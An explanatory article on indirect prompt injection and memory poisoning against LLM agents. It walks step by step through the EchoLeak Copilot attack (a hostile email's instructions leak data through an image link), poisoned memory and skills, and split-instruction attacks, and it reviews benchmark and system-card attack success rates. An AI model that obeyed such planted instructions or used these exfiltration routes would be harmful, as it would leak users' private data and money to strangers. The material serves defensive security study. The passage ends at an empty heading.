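# Attacks on LLM agents that leave the model's weights unchanged: indirect prompt injection, poisoned memory and delayed threats

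## What an agent reads, what it keeps and where an attacker can write

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues the text it is given. An LLM agent combines such a model with software that turns some of its output into actions, such as searching an inbox, opening a web page or running a command. After the user gives the agent a task, the software runs the model repeatedly, adding the outcome of each action to the model's input, until the task ends.

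Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers. Anyone can send an email or publish a web page, and an agent that reads it may treat a sentence in it as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't change the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produced. Some of these attacks take effect during the task in which the agent reads the text. In others, the text stays in a document collection or the agent's own notes and can take effect weeks later in an unrelated conversation.

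### One request, step by step

An invented email assistant, for example, has five tools: read the inbox, search it, send, reply and forward. The simulated assistant in *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) has the same five. Dana, the invented assistant's user, is planning a staff dinner and types a request to find the restaurant's latest quote and send Tom the price.

1. The application assembles the model's first input: the developer's system instructions, a description of each tool, and Dana's request.
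2. The model outputs a tool call, which consists of the name of the search tool and a search phrase.
3. The application runs the search and appends the tool result, here the full text of the restaurant's email.
4. The application runs the model again on the longer input. This time the output is a call to the send tool, with Tom's address and the price.
5. The application sends the message and appends a confirmation.
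6. One more run yields ordinary text with no tool call. The loop stops and Dana sees the answer.

*How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes the same division of labour, in which the model emits a structured request and other code carries it out. A hijacked model can therefore do harm only through requests that another program executes, so a defender can check those requests before they run.

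The context is all the text that the model receives at one step. An interaction is everything the agent does to serve one user request, so the six steps above make one interaction. A session is one conversation and may contain several interactions. A new session starts with an empty conversation history.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, write the loop as a pair of rules. Slightly simplified, and with $\theta$ added for the weights, they are

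$$a_k \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_{k-1}), \qquad c_k = c_{k-1} \oplus (a_k, y_k).$$

The action $a_k$ at step $k$ depends on the weights $\theta$ and the context so far. The application then appends the action and its result $y_k$ to form the next context. Nothing in the loop changes $\theta$, so if the agent behaves differently at step 4 than at step 2, the cause is the context (or the randomness of sampling).

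Under the second rule, a hostile sentence that enters at step 3 is still there at steps 4, 5 and 6, and the model processes it again each time. Wen and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using tasks, with no defence in place. In tasks of four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the hostile text arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and never with the fourth. Some of that gap may come from the tasks themselves, since those that expose an agent to hostile text on the first call may differ in other ways from those that expose it on the third.

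### Where text waits between steps

A language model by itself has no persistent state, meaning anything that survives one interaction and can influence a later one. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a stateless function from a sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process) to a probability distribution over the next token. Anthropic's programming interface is also stateless by default, so an application that uses it must send the whole conversation again with each request. When an assistant "remembers" that Dana is vegetarian, some program has saved that fact outside the model and put it back into the context.

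Conversation history is the simplest kind. A hostile email from Dana's first request remains in the context when she makes her third, as long as she stays in the same session and the history still fits. When it no longer fits, Anthropic's agent software replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. A user can also resume an old session, which restores its full context. Li, Huang and their co-authors tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that all three loaded a forged transcript entry as a genuine user message on resume. To exploit this, an attacker must be able to alter the saved transcript, which requires much more access than sending an email.

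A retrieval store is a collection of documents or records from which the system fetches those most similar to the current query. To compare them, the system usually uses an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length one, it equals the sum of the products of their coordinates. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates with no readable meaning. The example here uses two invented coordinates, the first standing roughly for travel and the second for money.

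| Record | Vector | Similarity to "What will the Oslo trip cost?" (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| A: Dana prefers aisle seats | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| B: Dana's accountant is Priya | (0, 1) | 0.60 |
| C: Travel claims are due on the 25th | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |

Top-k search returns the k highest-scoring records. With k = 2, the question about Oslo brings C and A into the context and leaves B in the store. A question about tax, with the vector (0, 1), would bring B and C instead. The score reflects only closeness of subject, so a false record by a stranger ranks as high as a true one by Dana if the vectors match. Storing a record also achieves little for the attacker unless a related query retrieves it. In *Zombie Agents* (2026), a paper on lasting control of agents through their memory, a stored payload (the attacker's text) stays dormant as long as the user's queries are unrelated to it.

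Agent memory consists of records that the system writes during use and brings back in later sessions. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) divides memory systems by which component writes the records. In tool-based systems, the assistant's own model calls a memory tool. ChatGPT works this way, and Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. In the other kind, a separate program monitors the conversation and extracts what to keep; the paper's example is Mem0. If Dana mentions her diet, a tool-based assistant calls the memory tool during the agent loop, whereas Mem0's extraction runs alongside the loop or after it.

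An application can inspect a tool call before executing it. Pulipaka and colleagues argue that an external memory manager removes this chance to intervene, because the system has already taken in the hostile content by the time the manager runs. The application can still check what the manager saves, but that check covers only the extracted sentence, without the suspicious email it came from.

Their notation covers both kinds. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the stored memories, $U$ the user's input together with any attached document, and $W$, $R$ and $G$ the steps of writing, retrieving and generating:

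$$\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W(U, \mathcal{M}), \qquad y = G(U', R(U', \mathcal{M}')).$$

The attacker controls only a document inside the first input $U$. The later input $U'$ comes from the user and may be harmless. For the attack to work, the writer must save the hostile record, the retriever must fetch it, and the model must act on it.

These stores can overlap. For example, Anthropic lets paying users have Claude search their past chats by retrieval, which turns old conversation history into something like a retrieval store.

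A skill is a reusable file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task matches it. Users can install skills from third parties, and agents can revise them. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the agent starts with 21 general and 309 tool-specific skills and can update both kinds as it works. Hostile text can therefore arrive with the download or through a revision that the agent makes after reading something. Skills are hard to police because they are supposed to contain instructions, so an imperative sentence that would look out of place in a note about Dana's diet looks normal in a skill.

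### Why a model can take data for instructions

Suppose the restaurant's email ends with a request that any assistant reading it forward Dana's recent invoices to an outside address. Dana's own message is also a request written in English, and by step 4 both are in the same context.

Operating systems keep instructions and data apart as a basic protection, but an LLM's context window typically mixes them, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out. Developers use special markers to show which text comes from the system instructions, the user or a tool. They also train the model to rank these sources, so that it treats a tool result as information rather than a command. But the markers are in the same stream of tokens as the text they label, and *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the ranking as "a training objective and a behavioral expectation,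 not an architectural guarantee".

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how role labels affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the role from the activations. The passages were the same, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. They then took a conversation containing a model's own reasoning and relabelled all of it as user text. The probes still assigned the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text, because the style of the words overrode the label.

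The same measure predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion about roles to 70% where they found the most. This is a correlation, but a second experiment supports a causal explanation. When the researchers changed the style of hostile text but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The method requires access to a model's activations, so only the developer can run it on a closed model.

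*Ring-0 by Default* goes further and claims that the model cannot tell user requests, tool output and files apart. That is too strong as a description of behaviour, because models resist hostile text much of the time. In the agent test by Ye and colleagues, plain injected commands succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one, which had a rate of 26%. However, a better-disguised version succeeded in 56–70% of attempts on all of them, so resistance to familiar attacks does not ensure resistance to new ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists possible remedies, including typed regions of context and external policy engines that determine which content may authorise an action.

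*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a gap. A payload can be a false fact as well as a command. The restaurant's email might contain no instruction, only a false bank account number. When Dana asks the agent to pay the deposit, it follows her instruction but puts the attacker's number in the payment call.

### What the attacker has to reach

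In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes the user's message, usually to get around the developer's restrictions. In indirect injection, which Greshake and colleagues described in 2023, the attacker only needs to be able to put text in something the agent will read. The attacker in *Trojan Hippo Bench* can send Dana an email but cannot change the agent's code, its system instructions or her queries, and cannot directly read or write the memory store. Das and colleagues assume this attacker knows the system instructions and the tool interface, because someone could learn about a public product by building a replica. In *Hidden in Memory*, the attacker does not know the system instructions. Other studies assume more access than either paper, such as the ability to write records directly into the store.

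A weight backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone puts into a model's parameters by training or editing. It usually activates in response to a trigger, often a rare phrase. To install one, the attacker must influence the training data or the training process, or tamper with a model file that others will download. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that a weight backdoor leaves no trace in the agent's memory for an auditor to find. Wiping the memory doesn't remove it either. Deleting the record does remove text planted in memory, but replacing the model does not. Writers use the word "sleeper" for both kinds of attack, and they can look alike to users because the assistant may behave well until the attack takes effect.

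### What a success rate counts

Most of the evidence on these attacks is reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Each study defines "attempt" and "goal" differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly comparing such rates can mislead, using examples from jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). One published comparison reported 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. But the new method in effect succeeded if any of 392 sampled responses was harmful, while the older method was allowed only one response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries with probability $1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$.

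Scoring errors can also make equal systems look different. In another of their examples, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and an automated judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each system.

Agent studies vary just as much. Das and colleagues use an automated search to refine a hostile email for up to 40 rounds, and count a success when the agent emails the attacker all the personal data in the user's message. The *Plant, Persist, Trigger* benchmark uses the same attack templates on every model and checks each run against hard-coded rules about which actions occurred, in what order and with what values. The first design estimates what a persistent attacker could achieve against one system, while the second measures how well a fixed attack works across many. Studies of delayed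 attacks may also report each stage separately, which makes their success rates easy to misread. For example, if a hypothetical system saves 90% of hostile records, later retrieves 60% of those and acts on 70% of what it retrieves, the whole attack succeeds about 38% of the time, but a study could present any of these four figures as its success rate.

The last line of the restaurant's email might make the agent send out the invoices before Tom gets his price. Or the agent might store the line as a memory and retrieve it months later, when Dana asks about her tax return, or never retrieve it because no query matches it. The model's weights are the same in every case. Once an agent has read hostile text, what determines whether the text takes effect immediately, later or never?

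## EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and tried it on products of the time and on mock applications they built.

One target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. The researchers put instructions in a part of the page that browsers don't display. In one session, a researcher played a journalist who asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, turned the conversation to the user's work and name, and later pressed the user to follow a suspicious link. The injected instructions were to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but they included no tactics. Bing Chat normally ended a session when a user typed a jailbreak, yet similar text worked when it came from a web page.

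The mock applications had email, an address book and a simple memory. In one, a hostile email made the assistant forward that email to the user's contacts, so the attack could spread from one assistant to the next. In another, the assistant saved part of the payload to its memory. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then followed the payload again.

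Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates. They reported that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes, but that an attack on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot was much less effective in larger programs. They also said that Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product for office work, was starting to process incoming messages automatically, but they couldn't test it because they had no access.

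### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave part of this problem its name long before chatbots. It tells a lightly altered true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company's billing records were stored. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the records.

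Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, which they could do only if they had one.

Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on a security blog, applied the term to ChatGPT after OpenAI introduced plugins. An email assistant also fits the description, because it has its user's access to files and messages, and text from a stranger can direct it. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to a language model. The compiler wrote statistics and debugging output for separate purposes, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model generates its output from everything in its context, with no dependable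 record of which input sentence led to which output sentence.

For this reason David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls LLMs "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). He advises developers to limit what a misled model can do. He cites a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes that person's text. Under this rule, an assistant that had just read a stranger's email could not open the company's files.

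### From the inbox to the attacker's server

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the material the employee can access, including email, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds relevant passages to the model's context. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could exploit this search to attack the employee by sending a single email. Aim named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Aim's account is *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

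If Dana's employer used Copilot, the attack would have gone as follows.

1. A stranger sends Dana an email containing instructions meant for Copilot. She doesn't have to open it.
2. Some time later, Dana asks Copilot about the company's leave policy. The search ranks the email as relevant and puts it into the context with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out sensitive information from the context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
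4. Dana's browser displays the answer and automatically requests the image. The request carries the information to the attacker's server.

Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because Dana doesn't have to click on anything, though she does have to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in the case study *EchoLeak*, assume the victim asks Copilot something at least occasionally. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, instead says Copilot scans email in the background and acts on what it finds. Dana would then not need to ask anything, but Ravia describes retrieval as a response to the user's query, and his technical account is more detailed.

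The attacker can't know what Dana will ask. Ravia assumes for simplicity that Copilot uses a vector search like the one in the Oslo example. In such a search, a short email on one subject would match few questions. Aim's test email was long and covered several workplace subjects. A retrieval system may split such a text into chunks and index each one separately, which gives a query more chances to match. Ravia reports that questions on various topics retrieved the email, but he gives no figures, and Aim didn't know which retrieval method Copilot used.

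According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the context: the conversation so far, passages that Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The 2026 paper *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says that the hostile email also caused the assistant to retrieve further data. Ravia's explanation doesn't need that step, because Dana's own question has already brought internal documents into the context.

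Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own, but the attack did not need it to. In Dana's restaurant request, the model's last run produced only ordinary text, which a defender who checked only tool calls would have let through. In EchoLeak, the attack worked through the model's final text, because a browser that displays an image also sends a request for it.

Microsoft had several protections, and Aim's attack got past all of them. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed external links from answers, and a browser policy limited which sites the page could load images from. Copilot's source references should also have shown Dana that an outside email had contributed to the answer. Only the classifier was meant to keep hostile instructions from reaching the model, and Ravia argues that developers lack the realistic examples needed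 to train one well.

Ravia also claims that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's question-and-answer page *EchoLeak* contradicts this, as it mentions that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email. That setting would have kept the message out of the context at step 2, but it would also have stopped Copilot from helping with messages from customers and suppliers.

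### Severity, repair and recurrence

Microsoft scored the flaw at 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", on CVSS, a standard severity scale. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it at 7.5, or "high". The record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows where they differ. Both give 3.9 for ease of exploitation, but Microsoft gives 4.7 for impact and the NVD 3.6. Microsoft counted a small effect on the integrity of data as well as the loss of confidentiality. It also judged that the flaw let an attacker cross from one security domain into another, and in that case CVSS multiplies the sum by 1.08:

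$$1.08 \times (3.9 + 4.7) \approx 9.3, \qquad 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5.$$

Neither number is a probability of attack. Both assessments classify the attack as needing no user interaction, which is true only if asking Copilot a question counts as normal use of the product rather than taking part in the attack.

No one has reported a real victim. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives "No" under "Exploited". Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Microsoft runs the service. Reddy and Gujral say the leak would have looked like a broken image or link, so a victim would have had little to report.

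Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025, found more problems in May and completed the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim waited until 11 June to publish. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a repair and that it took so long partly because the flaw was new. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from external content. A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) listed its defences against indirect injection, which included ways to mark and detect untrusted text and "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods". Such blocking works however the attacker words the email, but only against known routes.

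Researchers found similar flaws in Copilot both before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a new chain of flaws in Copilot's enterprise version that needed one click. Other companies' products had similar weaknesses. In ShadowLeak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also covers, a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a Gmail inbox and send data to an attacker's address. The request came from the agent's own servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected it.

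EchoLeak was new because it worked without the user clicking a link or pointing the assistant to the hostile text. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, so Reddy and Gujral overstate its novelty when they call it the first known prompt injection to achieve concrete data theft from a production system.

EchoLeak proves that a stranger's email could get private data out of a widely used product despite its maker's protections, but not how often such attacks succeed. Aim spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot and published an attack chain that worked. It didn't report how many questions failed to retrieve the email or how often the model ignored the email's instructions. Reddy and Gujral can't supply these figures because they worked from public information and ran no experiments. Their table of defences that would have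 stopped the attack is theoretical, although their text refers at one point to "our tests". Success rates have to come from benchmarks such as AgentDojo.

### Waiting in the mailbox

Weeks might pass between the stranger's email and Dana's question about leave. Let $t_a$ be the time at which the text arrives, $t_r$ the time at which the model first reads it, and $t_h$ the time of the harm. Then

$$t_h - t_a = \underbrace{(t_r - t_a)}_{\text{delay before reading}} + \underbrace{(t_h - t_r)}_{\text{delay after reading}}.$$

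In EchoLeak, the delay before the model read the email could last minutes or months, and the model would never read it if Dana never asked a suitable question. The delay after reading was only the time the model took to write its answer and the browser took to display it, so the harm occurred in the same interaction as the reading.

EchoLeak is therefore not a sleeper attack, even though the email could sit unnoticed for a long time. Before Dana's question, the email had not influenced the model and Copilot had not copied any of it into a memory, so deleting the email then would have removed the threat. Microsoft's repair could also protect Dana from hostile emails that had arrived earlier, since they still had to pass through the repaired service to do any harm. If the attack succeeded, an investigator with full logs could find the email, the answer and the image request in the record of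 a single interaction.

In Greshake and colleagues' memory demonstration, the delay came after the assistant had read the payload. It saved part of the payload in one session and followed it again in a later one. Deleting the original source between the two sessions would not have helped, because the assistant had its own copy. Their Bing Chat test produced a shorter delay of the same kind. If the user didn't give a name at first, the chatbot could ask again several replies later, because the injected text stayed in the conversation.

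EchoLeak also worked in conversations of several turns, according to Ravia. The earlier turns gave the attacker more to steal, because anything Dana had already typed was in the context when the email entered it. The attacker couldn't choose when the instructions would take effect, because that depended on when Dana asked a question that brought the email into the context. Her question also determined which documents came with it, so a question about salaries might have exposed much more than one about the cafeteria menu.

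## AgentDojo and later tests: how often an injection works within one task

To measure how often an injection works, researchers have to run it many times against an agent whose inbox, files and bank account they control. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides simulated workplaces for this. An earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, gave the model a single hostile tool result and recorded how it reacted. In AgentDojo, an agent has to choose its own tools, find the relevant material and finish the user's task, with the hostile text somewhere in what it reads. Another benchmark, WASP (Evtimov and colleagues, 2025), tests agents that browse websites.

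### One pairing, scored twice

AgentDojo has four environments: an office workspace (email, calendar and files), the chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each contains invented data, tools that read or change the data, a list of user tasks and a list of attacker tasks. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. One attacker task in the same environment is to make the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

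1. The test software writes the attacker's text into a placeholder in the bill, where an outsider could plausibly put it.
2. The agent receives the user's request and calls the tool that reads files.
3. The tool result brings the bill and the attacker's text into the context.
4. The agent makes further tool calls until it considers the task finished.
5. Two short programs inspect the bank's records. One checks whether the agent paid the bill correctly, and the other checks whether it sent money to the attacker.

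| What the agent did | Useful to the user | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the bill only | Yes | No |
| Paid the bill and the attacker | No | Yes |
| Paid the attacker only | No | Yes |
| Paid neither | No | No |

Utility under attack is the share of pairings with a "yes" in the middle column, and the targeted attack success rate is the share with a "yes" in the last column. Debenedetti and colleagues also run every user task without an attack to measure benign utility. An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, and only the utility scores would show that it was useless. The researchers score the results with ordinary programs because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

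Within each environment, the benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker task. In the order workspace, Slack, travel and banking, the 2024 version therefore had

$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629$$

security tests, built from 97 user tasks and 27 attacker tasks. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). The same paper describes a useful control, in which the attacker's task goes to the agent openly, as if the user had requested it. If the agent can't complete the task even then, its failure to complete it under attack is no evidence of resistance.

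### Results in 2024

The main attack was a generic message telling the agent it had to do another task before the user's. Against GPT-4o, one of the two most capable models in the study, it succeeded in 47.7% of tests when the message named both the user and the model correctly. Leaving out both names made little difference (45.8%), but getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. The paper's introduction gives a rate below 25% for the "best performing agents", which can't include GPT-4o.

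Success rates varied widely around the average. Attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of what the agent read there. One travel attack never succeeded. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information, and the agent often did only one. Hostile text worked best near the end of a tool result, with an average success rate of up to 70%.

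More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often followed the injected instruction but failed to complete the attacker's task. A low success rate in 2024 could therefore reflect a model's lack of ability rather than its resistance to injection.

### Competitions and developers' figures in 2026

Researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, applies it to 13 models from six providers. But developers of the strongest models have found that older tests no longer distinguish one release from the next. Anthropic and OpenAI both say in their system cards, where they report tests of new models, that they have dropped benchmarks on which recent models score close to the maximum.

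Both companies now use attacks from public red-teaming competitions, in which participants try to make models misbehave. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one large competition. Gray Swan, a security company, led the work, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

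Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark that builds on this competition. Participants attacked models in 28 new scenarios of coding, computer use (operating a graphical screen) and other tool use. Their goals included stealing or destroying data and making payments. Anthropic then tested its models on 1,130 of the attacks that had worked well across several models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar test with 1,810 of Gray Swan's attacks. In both reports, the rate for 15 attempts is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

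| Attack set | Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,130 attacks, Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| | Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| 1,810 attacks, OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | not given | 8.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both tests, with rates of 20% and 27%. Since the same model's rate differs between tests, Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not enough to rank Opus 5 above Astra. OpenAI's set includes later attacks, and OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards switched on, whereas Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards. Within each set, though, the newest model clearly improved on its predecessor. The earlier pattern, in which more capable models were more vulnerable, has also reversed in at least one family. Sol is the most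 capable version of GPT-5.6, and the two other versions had higher rates on Anthropic's set, at 30.4% and 43.9%.

These attacks are hard because the selection favours those that had already worked on several models. But nobody had adapted them to models released after the competition. Anthropic says its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable with the others, because participants had attacked that model directly and the set includes attacks they developed against it.

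Anthropic therefore also tests its models with Shade, a tool from Gray Swan that searches for attacks and learns from its attempts. Shade refined its attacks on 40 coding scenarios against earlier models, and Anthropic then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 attempts at each scenario. With extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. At least one attempt against Opus 5 succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Adding a detector that inspects tool results reduced this to four.

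How often an injection works also depends on the agent's environment. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

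Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack Opus 4.8 as a browser agent in 129 web environments that it had kept out of training, according to VentureBeat. The article's headline gives a hijacking rate of 31% before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero across 129 scenarios for the next model. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. They aren't a random sample, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

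OpenAI's own tests also show how much a rate depends on the test's design. In its automated test of indirect injection, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and used the same family of attackers in the test, so some of the gain may come from Astra's familiarity with them. In another test, an agent doing a browsing task could reach a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra read or used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. The published rates for Sol therefore range from 3.1% for one attempt with a competition attack to 52% on the message board.

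### What repeated attempts add

The earlier calculation for 392 tries at a jailbreak applies to any number $n$ of independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$. The chance of at least one success is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. An attacker who can try 100 times will therefore probably succeed at least once against an agent that resists 99% of attacks.

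*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same risk as the expected number of queries per successful attack, which is the number of runs divided by the number of successes. At a 1% success rate, an attacker needs 100 queries on average, but still has a 37% chance of failing in all of the first 100.

Naik and colleagues' experiment also shows that an attacker can write an injection once and get a new attempt each time an employee asks a suitable question. In a simulated company, a coordinating agent gave work to a database agent and an email agent. The attacker put hostile text in one field of a public table. When an employee with access to private records asked an ordinary question, the database agent could read that text and fetch employees' Social Security numbers, and the coordinator could then have the email agent send them to the attacker. The researchers ran 3,000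 tests on each of five models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attacks.

In most published tests, risk grows more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares those and other results from this section with the rates expected if attempts were independent and each had the same single-attempt success rate.

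| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's attack set | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding scenarios | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

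One reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. If an attack always succeeds in one of 100 scenarios and never in the other 99, the average success rate for one attempt is 1%, as in the first calculation. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has still broken only one, so the rate remains 1% instead of rising to 63%. More generally, the curve $1-(1-p)^n$ flattens as $p$ rises, so averaging it over scenarios with different success rates gives a lower result than applying it to the average rate.

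Attempts against the same scenario may also resemble each other, and a model that doesn't follow one wording probably won't follow a close copy. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* runs its models at temperature zero, where they always choose the most probable next token. Repeating an identical attack at that setting should produce nearly the same result, so extra attempts would add little.

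But the formula may understate the risk if an attacker learns from failures, because later attempts can then be more likely to succeed. Anthropic points out that, outside the laboratory, repeated attempts on one person also increase the chance of detection. An attacker who plants text on a public web page can get many attempts more easily, because every agent that visits the page provides another.

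### An instruction in pieces

Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Inject*, tested whether hostile text needs to contain a complete instruction. They split the attacker's instruction into two fragments, placed them in a long document, and added a cue that prompted the agent to combine them. A person or filter looking at either fragment alone would not see the full instruction.

An automated search then refined the attack. One language model scored each run from 1 to 10 by how close the agent came to the attacker's goal, and another used the score and a written explanation to revise the fragments and the cue. The search stopped when a version reached the goal or progress stalled. A real attacker would need a copy of the target agent to practise on, but not access to the model's weights.

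Lee and colleagues tested seven models in simulated email, GitHub and Slack environments. When the instruction was split into fragments surrounded by about 8,000 tokens of filler, the average success rate was 61.4%. A similar search that kept the instruction in one place, modelled on the method in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, reached 32.8%. Each attack went through many trial runs, so 61.4% isn't the chance that a single untested email would work, and it can't be compared with the single-attempt rates in the system cards. The difference between the two searches is more informative, though it combines the effects of splitting the instruction and adding filler. The attack also worked when the fragments arrived in separate tool results, which matters for any defence that inspects results one at a time.

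### When the attacker is selling something

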